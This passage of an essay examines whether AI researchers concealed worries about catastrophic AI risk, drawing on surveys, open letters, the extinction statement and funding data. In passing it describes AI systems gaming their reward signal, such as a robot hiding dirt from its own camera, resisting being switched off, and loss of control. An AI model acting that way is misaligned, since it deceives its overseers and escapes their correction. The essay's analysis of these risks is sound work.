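A University College London survey seems to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words rather than giving probabilities, and a researcher sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk.

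O'Donovan and colleagues present this figure as a corrective to the attention that politicians and the press give to extinction. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of describing risk. Their own question has the opposite weakness, because each person could name only their greatest worry. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread lies and gives extinction a 5 percent chance might well write "misinformation". That person would count towards the worried half in AI Impacts' results but would be missing from the 3.4 percent.

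Researchers' greatest worry was the same in both surveys. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, the spread of false information came first, with 86 percent saying "substantial" or "extreme". Some of the other answers in the London survey also concern catastrophe, with a further 4 percent of people naming alignment and control and 1 percent naming human disempowerment. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. Malicious use might include engineered pandemics as well as spam, but respondents seldom said which they meant.

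The response rate was also lower than AI Impacts achieved. The London team invited 99,516 people and reports a rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the number who started the survey, but the responses it analysed came from about 4 percent of those invited. Neither team can know how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

One result in the London survey supports disbelief as an explanation. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Those who doubted AGI were far more likely to worry about hype. It makes sense that people who don't expect such machines would not warn about them and would be irritated by those who did.

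### A test of pluralistic ignorance

Only one of these surveys measured what researchers believed their colleagues thought as well as what they thought themselves. In May and June 2022, a team led from New York University surveyed people who work on natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey, published as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023), asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what percentage of active researchers in the field they thought would agree with each one. The results cover 327 people with at least two recent papers, about 5 percent of all who met that criterion.

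This makes it possible to test for pluralistic ignorance. If people were hiding a view from one another, more of them should agree with it than their colleagues predict. The table shows actual and predicted agreement with the statement about catastrophe and with four others.

| Statement, shortened | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
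| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for the field | 56% | 58% |
| Existing methods, scaled up, could solve any important problem in the field | 47% | 17% |
| Most research published in the field is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |

The responses to the statement about scaling are an example of a collective mistake. Researchers thought that nearly half of their colleagues believed bigger versions of existing systems would be enough, when fewer than one in five did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion had given a misleading impression of what the field believed. By contrast, researchers underestimated support for the statements in the last two rows, as pluralistic ignorance would predict. The team suggests that people who think poorly of the field's research may be less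 willing to say so in public.

Researchers' predictions about catastrophe showed no such gap. They predicted that 37 percent of their colleagues were worried, and the true figure was 36 percent, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. If a large group had been successfully hiding its concern, the prediction should have been well below 36 percent.

The averages could still conceal some ignorance. People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle. If a quarter of the respondents guessed 50 percent for that reason, the rest would have to average about 33 percent to produce the overall figure of 37, and 33 would be a slight underestimate. The question's format could also have raised the average. Respondents chose from five ranges, and the team counted everyone in the lowest, from 0 to 20 percent, as having said 10, even if they thought that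 only 2 percent of their colleagues were worried. These effects could hide a modest gap, but hardly one as large as in the opening section's hypothetical department, where 40 percent are worried and everyone guesses 5.

The word "plausible" is a bigger problem, because some respondents may have taken it to mean "possible" and others "likely". Several objected that nobody would ever give an AI the "big red button", while others thought that a faulty warning system could start a war during a crisis. Some said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than nuclear war. The word probably explains why 23 percent of respondents agreed with the statement but still expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world. The same ambiguity affected the predictions, so it distorts the comparison between predicted and actual agreement less than it distorts the 36 percent figure itself.

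Michael and colleagues also warn that some answers may be partly "signaling behavior", in which people show which camp they belong to. The sample came disproportionately from the United States, universities and Twitter. People who follow the field's arguments on Twitter may have a better idea of their colleagues' opinions than those who don't.

The result applies to one branch of AI in mid-2022. By then the subject had been gaining respectability for six years, so the test can't show what Krueger's labmates believed about one another in 2014. It also doesn't rule out fear as a reason for silence. A doctoral student may know that a third of the field shares their concern and still keep quiet because their supervisor doesn't share it.

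### Bensinger on opinions that spread slowly

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the small institute that had replied to Bostrom's critics in 2014, offered a different explanation in 2022. He thought many researchers had never heard the argument for catastrophic risk in detail, and that those who became convinced usually didn't tell everyone else. Talk of AGI sounded strange, colleagues might take it as an attack on the field, and scientists had few customs for discussing whether their research should go ahead. Each convert therefore persuaded hardly anyone, and the argument spread slowly.

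Bensinger thought money played only a small part in researchers' reticence. He pointed out that they could discuss AI risk far more than they did without endangering their jobs. He thought they avoided specific claims about the future because they wanted AI to sound important but also wanted to sound respectable. Someone with experience of a large technology company replied that people there were too absorbed in everyday technical problems to form views about the distant future, which is closer to lack of interest than to nervousness.

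The surveys give much more support to Bensinger's claim that the argument had not spread far than to his claim that nervousness held it back. Gates found that most researchers did not know the term "alignment", and Field later found that most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. But if many convinced people had been keeping quiet, the NLP researchers surveyed that same summer should have underestimated their colleagues' concern, and they didn't. Bensinger could reply that nervousness had kept the number of convinced people small in the first place. That is possible, but a survey taken at a single moment can't test it.

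### Whether surveys miss contempt

Other people in AI safety doubted that surveys could measure the field's attitude. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote that machine-learning researchers generally treated "safety" and "value alignment" as toxic terms, and often derided talk of superintelligence as unserious or science fiction. They added that "safety" was becoming more acceptable because it was associated with making systems reliable. A reader asked how this fitted with AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which many researchers had called Russell's problem important.

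The reply was that the description was based mainly on Hendrycks's years in the field, and that surveys don't always show how people feel about a research area or the people who work in it. People can also agree that an argument identifies an important problem without agreeing that anyone should work on it now. In the same 2016 survey, more than 60 percent of respondents gave Russell's problem a low priority at the time.

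The distinction is sound, and the later surveys support it. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 again called the problem important without calling it more valuable to work on. But Hendrycks and Woodside had claimed that researchers looked down on safety, not just that they gave it a low priority. Their evidence was one man's experience, which others can't easily check. He had also chosen to work on safety, and people in an unpopular specialty probably notice slights that others miss. Still, his impression matches those of Krueger and Saphra.

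A researcher who ticks "very important problem" on a survey may still dislike the people who talk about it, and may roll their eyes when a stranger at a conference mentions the end of the world. Surveys of belief therefore can't rule out mockery, and reports of mockery can't show what the people who kept quiet believed.

### The question nobody asked

AI Impacts, Michael and colleagues, Field and the London team all asked researchers what they thought about AI, but none asked whether respondents had ever held back a view about catastrophic risk, or why. Michael and colleagues came closest, because they also asked respondents to guess what other people thought, but they didn't ask whether respondents had voiced their own opinions. Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows asked only when they expected superintelligence to arrive.

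A survey could easily have included a question about why researchers kept quiet, with fear of ridicule, fear for a job or grant, doubt about the argument, lack of time, and never having thought about it as possible answers. People may not know their own motives or may prefer a flattering one, but their answers would still have been much better evidence than guesses from silence. Anyone who asks now will be relying on memories of a time when the subject was less respectable.

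## How warnings were worded to avoid ridicule

No survey asked researchers why they kept quiet, but the documents published by those who did speak give some evidence of how they expected colleagues to react. People who expect ridicule tend to choose mild words, leave the alarming part until late, and answer accusations in advance. People also choose mild words when they are unsure or want hundreds of others to sign the same text. Comparing a joint document with what its signers said elsewhere can help distinguish these motives.

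### The Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 letter

The conference that led to the Future of Life Institute's open letter ran from 2 to 5 January 2015. Its four themes were law, economics, how and when people might create human-level AI, and the long-term future of AI. According to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), participants spent all of Sunday on human-level AI and what might follow it. That afternoon Bostrom, Musk, Selman and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped pay for the event, spoke in a three-hour session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

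FLI released the letter within a week. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a research centre that also supported the conference, reported on 11 January that more than 70 people had signed. The letter itself, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and gives no indication of how the participants had spent their Sunday. It doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, and the closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

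People with widely different views could sign such a letter, and the signatories include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the sceptics LeCun and Etzioni. The AAAI reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine, noting that nearly 7,000 people, including many AAAI fellows, had signed the letter.

The more alarming material is in a longer document that accompanied the letter and had the same title. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published it under their own names. It begins with unemployment, lawsuits over self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, then moves to ordinary engineering failures, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that earns credit for the dirt it collects and so keeps dumping the same dirt and collecting it again. It discusses machines that might surpass people only in the second half.

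"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) made a case for safety research that even a sceptic could accept, including one who saw only a 1 percent chance of building machines that surpass humans at most cognitive tasks. It said that few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, and recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. It compared the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

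Russell and colleagues introduced the difficulty of controlling very capable systems with the words "It has been argued", and wrote that a system's tendency to avoid being switched off "could become problematic". The starkest phrase in their paper, that superintelligent machines might "threaten humanity", comes from a quotation about Stanford's long-running study of AI. They also quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

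They ended by noting that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". This is the clearest sign in the document that they were thinking about hostile readers. They finished this version after thousands of people had signed the letter, so they may have been answering an accusation they had already heard. The mild wording didn't prevent such accusations. In December, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied to ITIF in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* that their position was "not Luddism, but common sense".

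Russell had already made his own opinion public. The previous April, he had published an article with Hawking for a general audience about losing control of AI. The letter he drafted was milder than that article, probably because other people had to agree to it.

Some of the others weren't very worried. Selman, who contributed to both documents, told Popular Science that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer-term problems. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that studying it was a job for "a few people". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, said the organisers had wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". Atkinson asked for much the same thing at the ITIF debate in June. So the letter's tone reflects both concern for the field's image and real disagreement about the danger, and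 nobody can tell from the text alone how much each contributed.

Some supporters worried about how they themselves would look. When someone posted the letter on LessWrong as *Research Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, one reader asked whether a rush of signatures from the forum would look like a giant barking puppy, just when "serious people" were starting to pay attention. Another replied that the forum's members would go unnoticed among the other signatories.

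### Accidents in ordinary systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) avoided frightening scenarios almost entirely. The six researchers worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it is in the way of the quickest route, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers because it can't keep asking people what belongs to them. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or bring habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

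The problems are harder than they sound. A designer could take points away from a robot for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything in a building that a robot shouldn't break. The designer could instead penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would try to stop people from changing it. A better rule might compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

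Russell and colleagues had warned that very capable systems might manipulate or seize control of their reward signal. Amodei and colleagues presented this loss-of-control argument on a small scale, using the example of a robot that hides dirt from its own camera. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the extreme version, but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could lead to speculative, imprecise discussions. They wrote only one sentence about a machine that prevents people from switching it off, in their section on side effects.

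"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) discussed reward signals and cleaning robots, which researchers could experiment on at the time, rather than superintelligence, which they could not. That is a good scientific reason for the paper's focus, and fear of ridicule isn't needed to explain it. The paper also doesn't prove that its authors were privately more alarmed than they let on. Two of them, Dario Amodei and John Schulman, signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023, but language models had improved enormously by then, and the two men may have become more worried.

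Whatever the motive, the approach made the subject easier to discuss at work. The first safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference took place the same year, and Krueger remembers the open mockery mostly ending around then. A former researcher at a large technology company wrote, in a comment on Bensinger's post *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, that most engineers and scientists think about the ethics of their work only as far as other people reward them for it, so good arguments alone achieve little. If so, a respectable paper and a conference session could achieve more than a better argument about superintelligence.

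### The call for a pause

FLI was much blunter in March 2023. Its new open letter described "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds and called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at first, including Musk and Bengio, and The Guardian (2023) later put the total at more than 30,000. Few people at the leading AI laboratories signed, and no pause followed.

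Tegmark explained his aims six months later in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He said people had a great deal of "pent up anxiety" about AI but were afraid to express it in case others called them "Luddite scaremongers". He had wanted to make them feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and had never expected an immediate pause.

Tegmark's statement is direct testimony that an organiser of the letter had ridicule in mind. But it was also a convenient thing to say after the letter's demand had failed, and he didn't name anyone who had been afraid. The letter did get people talking. Tegmark pointed to US Senate hearings and to politicians who now seemed comfortable asking about the subject.

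### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety published its own warning, *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble explains that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. The organisers hoped to overcome this and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. Common knowledge, which means that people know something and also know that everyone else knows it, is the cure for pluralistic ignorance.

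In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said the organisers kept the statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the details could all support it. He said they left out proposals because "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. By his account, they first showed the statement to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and it then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

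More than 350 people had signed when Roose reported the story. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and less famous academics such as Krueger. LeCun and Meta's leaders didn't sign. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Ng was unconvinced, but in *Existential Risk?* he wrote that he really respected some of the signatories, and asked for a conversation about realistic risks.

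Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their worries only in private. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The "coming-out" description is hard to accept for the most famous signatories, because Altman had told the Senate earlier that month that the technology could "go quite wrong", and Hinton had already left Google to speak freely. It may be more accurate for the laboratory employees, but Roose didn't quote any of them.

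The survey of NLP researchers is also evidence against Hendrycks's account, because in mid-2022 the researchers had guessed their colleagues' concern about catastrophe almost exactly. Their guesses could have become inaccurate after ChatGPT, if many people had become worried within a few months and hadn't told each other. The preamble doesn't explain why speaking was difficult, so it doesn't settle the matter either. CIO Dive linked the difficulty to companies' rush to adopt AI and the jump in their share prices after AI announcements, which would make it a commercial pressure more than a fear of being laughed at.

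Ridicule seems to have been declining by then. *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, a commentary published that week, noted that "no one laughed" when the question of extinction came up at the White House this time.

| Document | Term for the danger | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | "potential pitfalls" | More research on robust and beneficial AI |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016 | "accidents" | Experiments on five technical problems |
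| Pause letter, March 2023 | "out-of-control race" | A six-month halt to training the largest models |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | "risk of extinction" | A "global priority", with no specific measures |

In 2023, the heads of three laboratories signed a sentence about extinction that did not ask them to stop anything, but they did not sign a request for a pause. If ridicule had still been the main obstacle, people at the laboratories should have found the sentence about extinction harder to sign. The comparison is imperfect because Hinton's resignation came between the two documents and may have made the subject more respectable. But it suggests that by then a request to pause their work deterred them more than the word "extinction" did.

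### What a signature meant

The short text was easy to sign but also easy to misunderstand. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer-security expert, signed it and then wrote that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and taken the sentence to mean that AI was "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

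In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan suspected that most signatories of the one-sentence statement thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a major scientific advance, and argued that more urgent harms should therefore get more weight. They hadn't surveyed the signatories, though Schneier agreed with them. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the statement didn't specify the risks, their severity, or who should deal with them. The number of signatures therefore can't show how many signatories expected a catastrophe, or how soon.

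People who were very worried complained instead that the warning was too weak. One reader of the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, objected that the sentence did not give extinction a substantial probability. The reader also thought the comparison with nuclear war made the danger seem smaller, because a nuclear war would leave survivors.

Another reader was frustrated that the organisers had stopped publishing new signatures at least a day before the launch. The reader argued that an academic who is nervous about speaking gains little from seeing Hinton's name, and would find it more useful to know who had signed at their own university. If the purpose was to help quiet people find each other, leaving out the later names was a serious failure.

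### The price of caution

The careful wording of FLI's 2015 letter had already led one journalist to miss its urgency. Popular Science's writer read the letter closely, spoke to Selman and Krakovna, and concluded that people who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority". The article later had to be corrected. The wording also failed to prevent alarming headlines from CNET and the BBC, whose journalists had read the letter quickly.

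Critics also thought that the field had accepted the techniques but ignored the reason for them. The essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that people who feared extinction first called their cause "AI safety", and others with smaller concerns then took over the name. Hendrycks and Woodside's remark about reliability fits this account.

A method that stops a robot from breaking vases may still be useful whatever its inventor believes. But a researcher who has never considered the larger danger has little reason to check whether the method would work on a machine much more capable than its makers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) criticises the same framing for a different reason. It compares three of the 2016 paper's problems with real cases and argues that existing frameworks didn't adequately cover what went wrong.

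Some people apparently still held back after the extinction statement. A reader commenting on *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies* had heard from people in AI governance that the "pragmatists" among them supported strong regulation but weren't free to say so yet. The reader thought this was probably wrong or at least exaggerated, and wanted the pragmatists to speak up now that Bengio and Hinton were openly warning of extinction. If the pragmatists did hold those views, politicians who listened to them were getting a weaker warning than the pragmatists thought was justified.

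## Whether talk of catastrophe reduced funding

Atkinson and the senior researchers who contacted Yampolskiy feared that frightening talk would reduce funding for AI research. They didn't say how much or how soon, but such a loss would be detectable. Governments would cut their AI research budgets, or investors would put less into AI companies. Funders might also keep supporting the field but refuse grants to the people who warned. The warnings were loudest in early 2015, when FLI released its first open letter, and in the spring of 2023, so any of these losses should have followed one of those periods.

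### What caused the AI winters

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for university research, wanted an outsider's opinion of AI. It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who had never worked in the field. According to his description of the job, reproduced in Complex Events' *Lighthill Report*, he spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers in person and by letter, and promised only to describe how AI looked to a lay person.

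Researchers had entered AI in the 1950s and 1960s with high hopes, but Lighthill found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". The council printed his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with replies from people who knew the subject better, among them Stuart Sutherland and Donald Michie. Despite these replies, the government relied on the survey when it ended support for AI research in most British universities, according to the encyclopaedia article *Lighthill report*.

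American funders were losing patience for similar reasons. Funding for machine translation had mostly ended after 1966, when a government committee found that the programs were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. In the early 1970s the Pentagon's research agency grew frustrated with a speech-understanding project at Carnegie Mellon and cut its grants to academic AI.

The collapse of the late 1980s began in business. Companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and on specialized computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Cheaper general-purpose computers then caught up with the specialized ones, and the market collapsed from 1987. In 1984, some leading researchers had predicted that pessimism among AI researchers would spread to the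 press and then to funders. They called the result an "AI winter", after the "nuclear winter" that scientists expected to follow a nuclear war.

Their prediction gives Atkinson little support, although it described talk among researchers leading to cuts. The pessimists of the 1980s doubted that AI would work, whereas the people who warned of catastrophe feared that it would work too well. Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing had both raised that fear long before Lighthill wrote, but it isn't among the usual explanations for either winter. Funders complained that the machines did too little. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, a 2015 interview with Russell in *Science*, notes in its abstract that slow progress during the winters had made worries about dangerous machines "seem far-fetched".

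Warnings could still help cause an AI winter by adding to the hype. Anyone who says superintelligence may arrive within ten years is also predicting a huge technical success, and a funder who believes it may feel cheated if it doesn't arrive. But this would require AI to disappoint people, and between 2015 and 2024 it mostly did better than they expected.

### Nuclear power and modified crops

Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are better precedents for the sceptics, because both technologies worked and still suffered setbacks when the public came to fear them.

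Russell blamed accidents for the decline of nuclear power, and the order of events mostly supports him. He noted that Italy abandoned nuclear power in 1990, four years after Chernobyl, and that Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland later announced plans to do the same. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because reactors cost far more than expected and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Part of the decline therefore had nothing to do with accidents or warnings, which weakens nuclear power as an example for both sides.

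Genetically modified crops are harder for Russell to explain, because fear kept a working technology off most of Europe's farms without an accident like Chernobyl. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, although nobody had shown that eating an approved one had made anyone ill. Europeans did have a recent reason to distrust officials on food, though it came from a different industry. The British government had spent years saying that beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to people.

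This precedent shows that alarm can damage a technology. European regulators stopped farmers from planting the crops, though farmers in North and South America continued to. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a law that kept certain models off the market in one region, which is closer to what Ng and LeCun feared in 2023 than to Atkinson's fear about research money. The campaign against the crops came largely from environmental groups, and most plant scientists disagreed with it. In AI, some of the field's most eminent researchers issued warnings, which should have made them more damaging if funders were inclined to listen.

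### Investment, public spending and attendance

The private investment figures below come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and, for the last two years, from its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They cover venture capital and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Stanford HAI also searched federal records for grants and contracts involving AI and published running totals. The table gives the difference between these totals from one year to the next. The attendance figures come from a fact sheet by NeurIPS (2025), the machine-learning conference where Gates and Field found many of the people they questioned.

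| Year | Private investment in AI, worldwide ($ billion) | US federal grants and contracts for AI ($ billion) | NeurIPS attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20.1 | 0.12 | 3,852 |
| 2016 | 25.7 | 0.14 | 5,231 |
| 2017 | 37.3 | 0.27 | 8,008 |
| 2018 | 43.1 | 0.49 | 8,648 |
| 2019 | 58.2 | 0.81 | 13,000 |
| 2020 | 73.8 | 1.24 | 22,823 (online) |
| 2021 | 145.4 | 2.44 | 17,091 (online) |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 4.00 | 15,390 |
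| 2023 | 104.3 | 4.87 | 16,382 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 5.85 | 19,756 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | – | 26,382 |

The table shows nothing resembling an AI winter. In 2016, the year after *Superintelligence* and FLI's letter made catastrophic AI risk famous, private investment rose by 28 percent and attendance at NeurIPS by 36 percent. By 2024, private investment was more than seven times its 2015 level, and federal spending had grown about 50-fold from a tiny base. Annual AI publications also rose, by Stanford HAI's count, from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 41 percent of all computer science publications.

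Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which draws on the same database as the investment column, notes that the figures exclude publicly traded companies and what firms spend on their own research and infrastructure. Google and Facebook paid for much of the progress in deep learning through such internal spending, so the table omits some of the money most likely to have mattered to Hinton's and LeCun's colleagues.

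A different weakness of the federal column is that it includes contracts for using AI as well as for studying it, although grants make up more than three-quarters of the total. Some of the growth may also come from relabelling, since a statistician who would have called a project "data analysis" in 2014 might have called it AI in 2022. But if researchers did relabel their work, that suggests they thought the word "AI" would help their applications rather than frighten funders.

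### The years when money fell

Private investment in AI fell by 22 percent in 2022 and by another 8 percent in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. The larger fall came before either document was published and mostly before ChatGPT was released. Interest rates were rising in 2022, and investors were pulling back from young technology companies of all kinds.

Investment in generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text and images, is more revealing. The systems that alarmed people in 2023 were mostly of this type, so investors scared by the warnings should have avoided these companies first. Percentages in Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index imply that private investment in generative AI rose about sevenfold, from just under $4 billion in 2022 to about $28.6 billion in 2023, the year hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement about the risk of extinction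 from AI.

One fall in public funding fits the sceptics' timing better. Federal spending on AI research outside defence fell about 5 percent, from $3.12 billion in the 2023 fiscal year to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to NITRD, the programme that coordinates American federal research on computing. Funding for a group of national AI research institutes led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) fell about 42 percent, from $118.5 million to $69 million. Congress settled most of the 2024 budget in March of that year, ten months after the extinction statement.

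NITRD gives no reason for the drop, but broader budget cuts are a more ordinary explanation than talk of catastrophe. Congress agreed in 2023 to limit domestic spending as part of a deal on the national debt, and in 2024 it cut the NSF's whole budget by about 8 percent. Funding for AI research fell by a smaller percentage than the budget of the NSF, which pays for much of that research. Although the Biden administration had been fairly receptive to the warnings and had issued an executive order on safe AI in October 2023, its request for 2025 included $3.32 billion for AI research, an increase of 11 percent.

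The next administration threatened a far larger cut. In May 2025 President Trump proposed cutting the NSF's budget by $4.9 billion, or 55.8 percent. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that he also asked to keep spending on AI and quantum computing at the previous year's level, a slight cut after inflation. The NSF promised to "sustain long-term investments" in AI research. Congress mostly rejected the plan, but in April 2026 the administration proposed nearly the same cut again. FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) reports that it would reduce the agency's budget from about $8.75 billion to $4 billion.

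These proposals could still hurt AI researchers, many of whom depend on general grants for computer science or mathematics. But when the Trump administration set out to halve the budget of a major science agency, it tried to protect AI. The administration had little sympathy for the warnings. In January 2025 it replaced Biden's order on safe AI and told agencies to undo anything that conflicted with its policy of keeping America ahead in AI. It objected to rules based on the warnings but continued to treat AI as a national priority.

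### Grants to the people who warned

Funders might instead have cut funding to the people who gave the warnings, but those people had little to lose at first. In 2015 Open Philanthropy found only a few small organisations working on catastrophic AI risk. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and Musk had just given FLI $10 million to distribute. FLI awarded about $7 million of grants to 37 research teams that summer. If Musk's whole gift and both budgets had been spent in 2015, they would have equalled about 6 cents for every $100 of private investment in AI.

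The grants then grew. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, about $5.6 million over five years to start Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2023 the NSF opened a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. Dietterich had complained to GiveWell in 2014 that agencies preferred to fund work on making AI more capable, and they still did. The $20 million, even if spent in a single year, would have been less than 1 percent of federal civilian spending on AI research.

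After the warnings of 2023, Britain set aside £100 million for a task force that became its AI Safety Institute, which Krueger helped to set up, and the United States created a similar institute with a much smaller budget. In 2025 both governments replaced "safety" in the institutes' names, Britain with "security" and the United States with "standards and innovation", which suggests that "safety" had become a political liability. Both institutes continued to test AI models.

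The closest thing to a counterexample is the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in April 2024, when the institute's subject was getting more attention than ever. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds" and said that the university's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring staff or raising money since 2020. So a leading group that warned about catastrophe did lose its ability to take grants, but because of its own university rather than a shortage of donors. The institute did not say that its publications about AI had prompted the faculty's actions. An administrative dispute is enough to explain the closure, but outsiders can't rule out that distaste for the subject made the faculty less patient.

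Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a government, company or foundation cut an AI grant or budget because researchers had talked about catastrophe. Atkinson gave no example in 2015 or 2016, and neither did the sceptics who later worried about regulation. Criticism can cost AI developers money, as it did in 2018, when Google decided not to renew its contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after protests that Whittaker helped to organise. But those protesters demanded that one company give up one named contract, whereas a warning that some future machine might kill everyone doesn't identify any particular funding to cut.

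Refusals, however, are harder to document than cancellations. Review panels work in confidence, and an official who finds a subject embarrassing can choose to fund something else. A researcher who expects to be turned down may never apply. The lack of documented cases is therefore strong evidence against large public cuts but much weaker evidence about individual applications.

### What growth can't rule out

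Machine learning grew quickly after 2015, and the obvious reason is that the technology worked. Neural networks learned to recognise images, translate languages and finally hold conversations, and investors could see products to sell. That success could easily have hidden any funding lost because of the warnings, since a field can grow quickly and still grow more slowly than it would have otherwise.

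Private investment grew by an average of about 25 percent a year between 2015 and 2024. If it would have grown by 30 percent a year without any warnings, for example, it would have reached about $213 billion in 2024 instead of $151.5 billion, and the warnings would have cost AI companies about $61 billion in that year alone. The table would still show the same figures, and most people would still conclude that the warnings had been harmless.

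To detect funding lost because of the warnings, economists would need a comparison, such as one between two countries or two branches of AI that were alike except that one was exposed to many more warnings. Nobody appears to have made one, and the obvious candidates are poor. Private investors put $109 billion into AI companies in the United States in 2024, nearly 12 times as much as they put into companies in China, even though many of the loudest warnings came from American universities and laboratories. But the United States also had the strongest companies and the most venture capital, and the Chinese figure leaves out large sums that the state invests through its own funds. Generative AI in 2023 is a slightly better test, because the warnings were specifically about that technology. Its funding grew sevenfold, which makes it very unlikely that the warnings seriously deterred investors,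 although funding might have grown eightfold without them.

At the ITIF debate, Atkinson said that research funds might dry up, but they did not. Six months later he made a weaker claim, that doomsday scenarios were likely to "erode" support. These figures can't be used to support or refute that claim, because a small erosion would be almost impossible to see amid such rapid growth.

### Money that the warnings attracted

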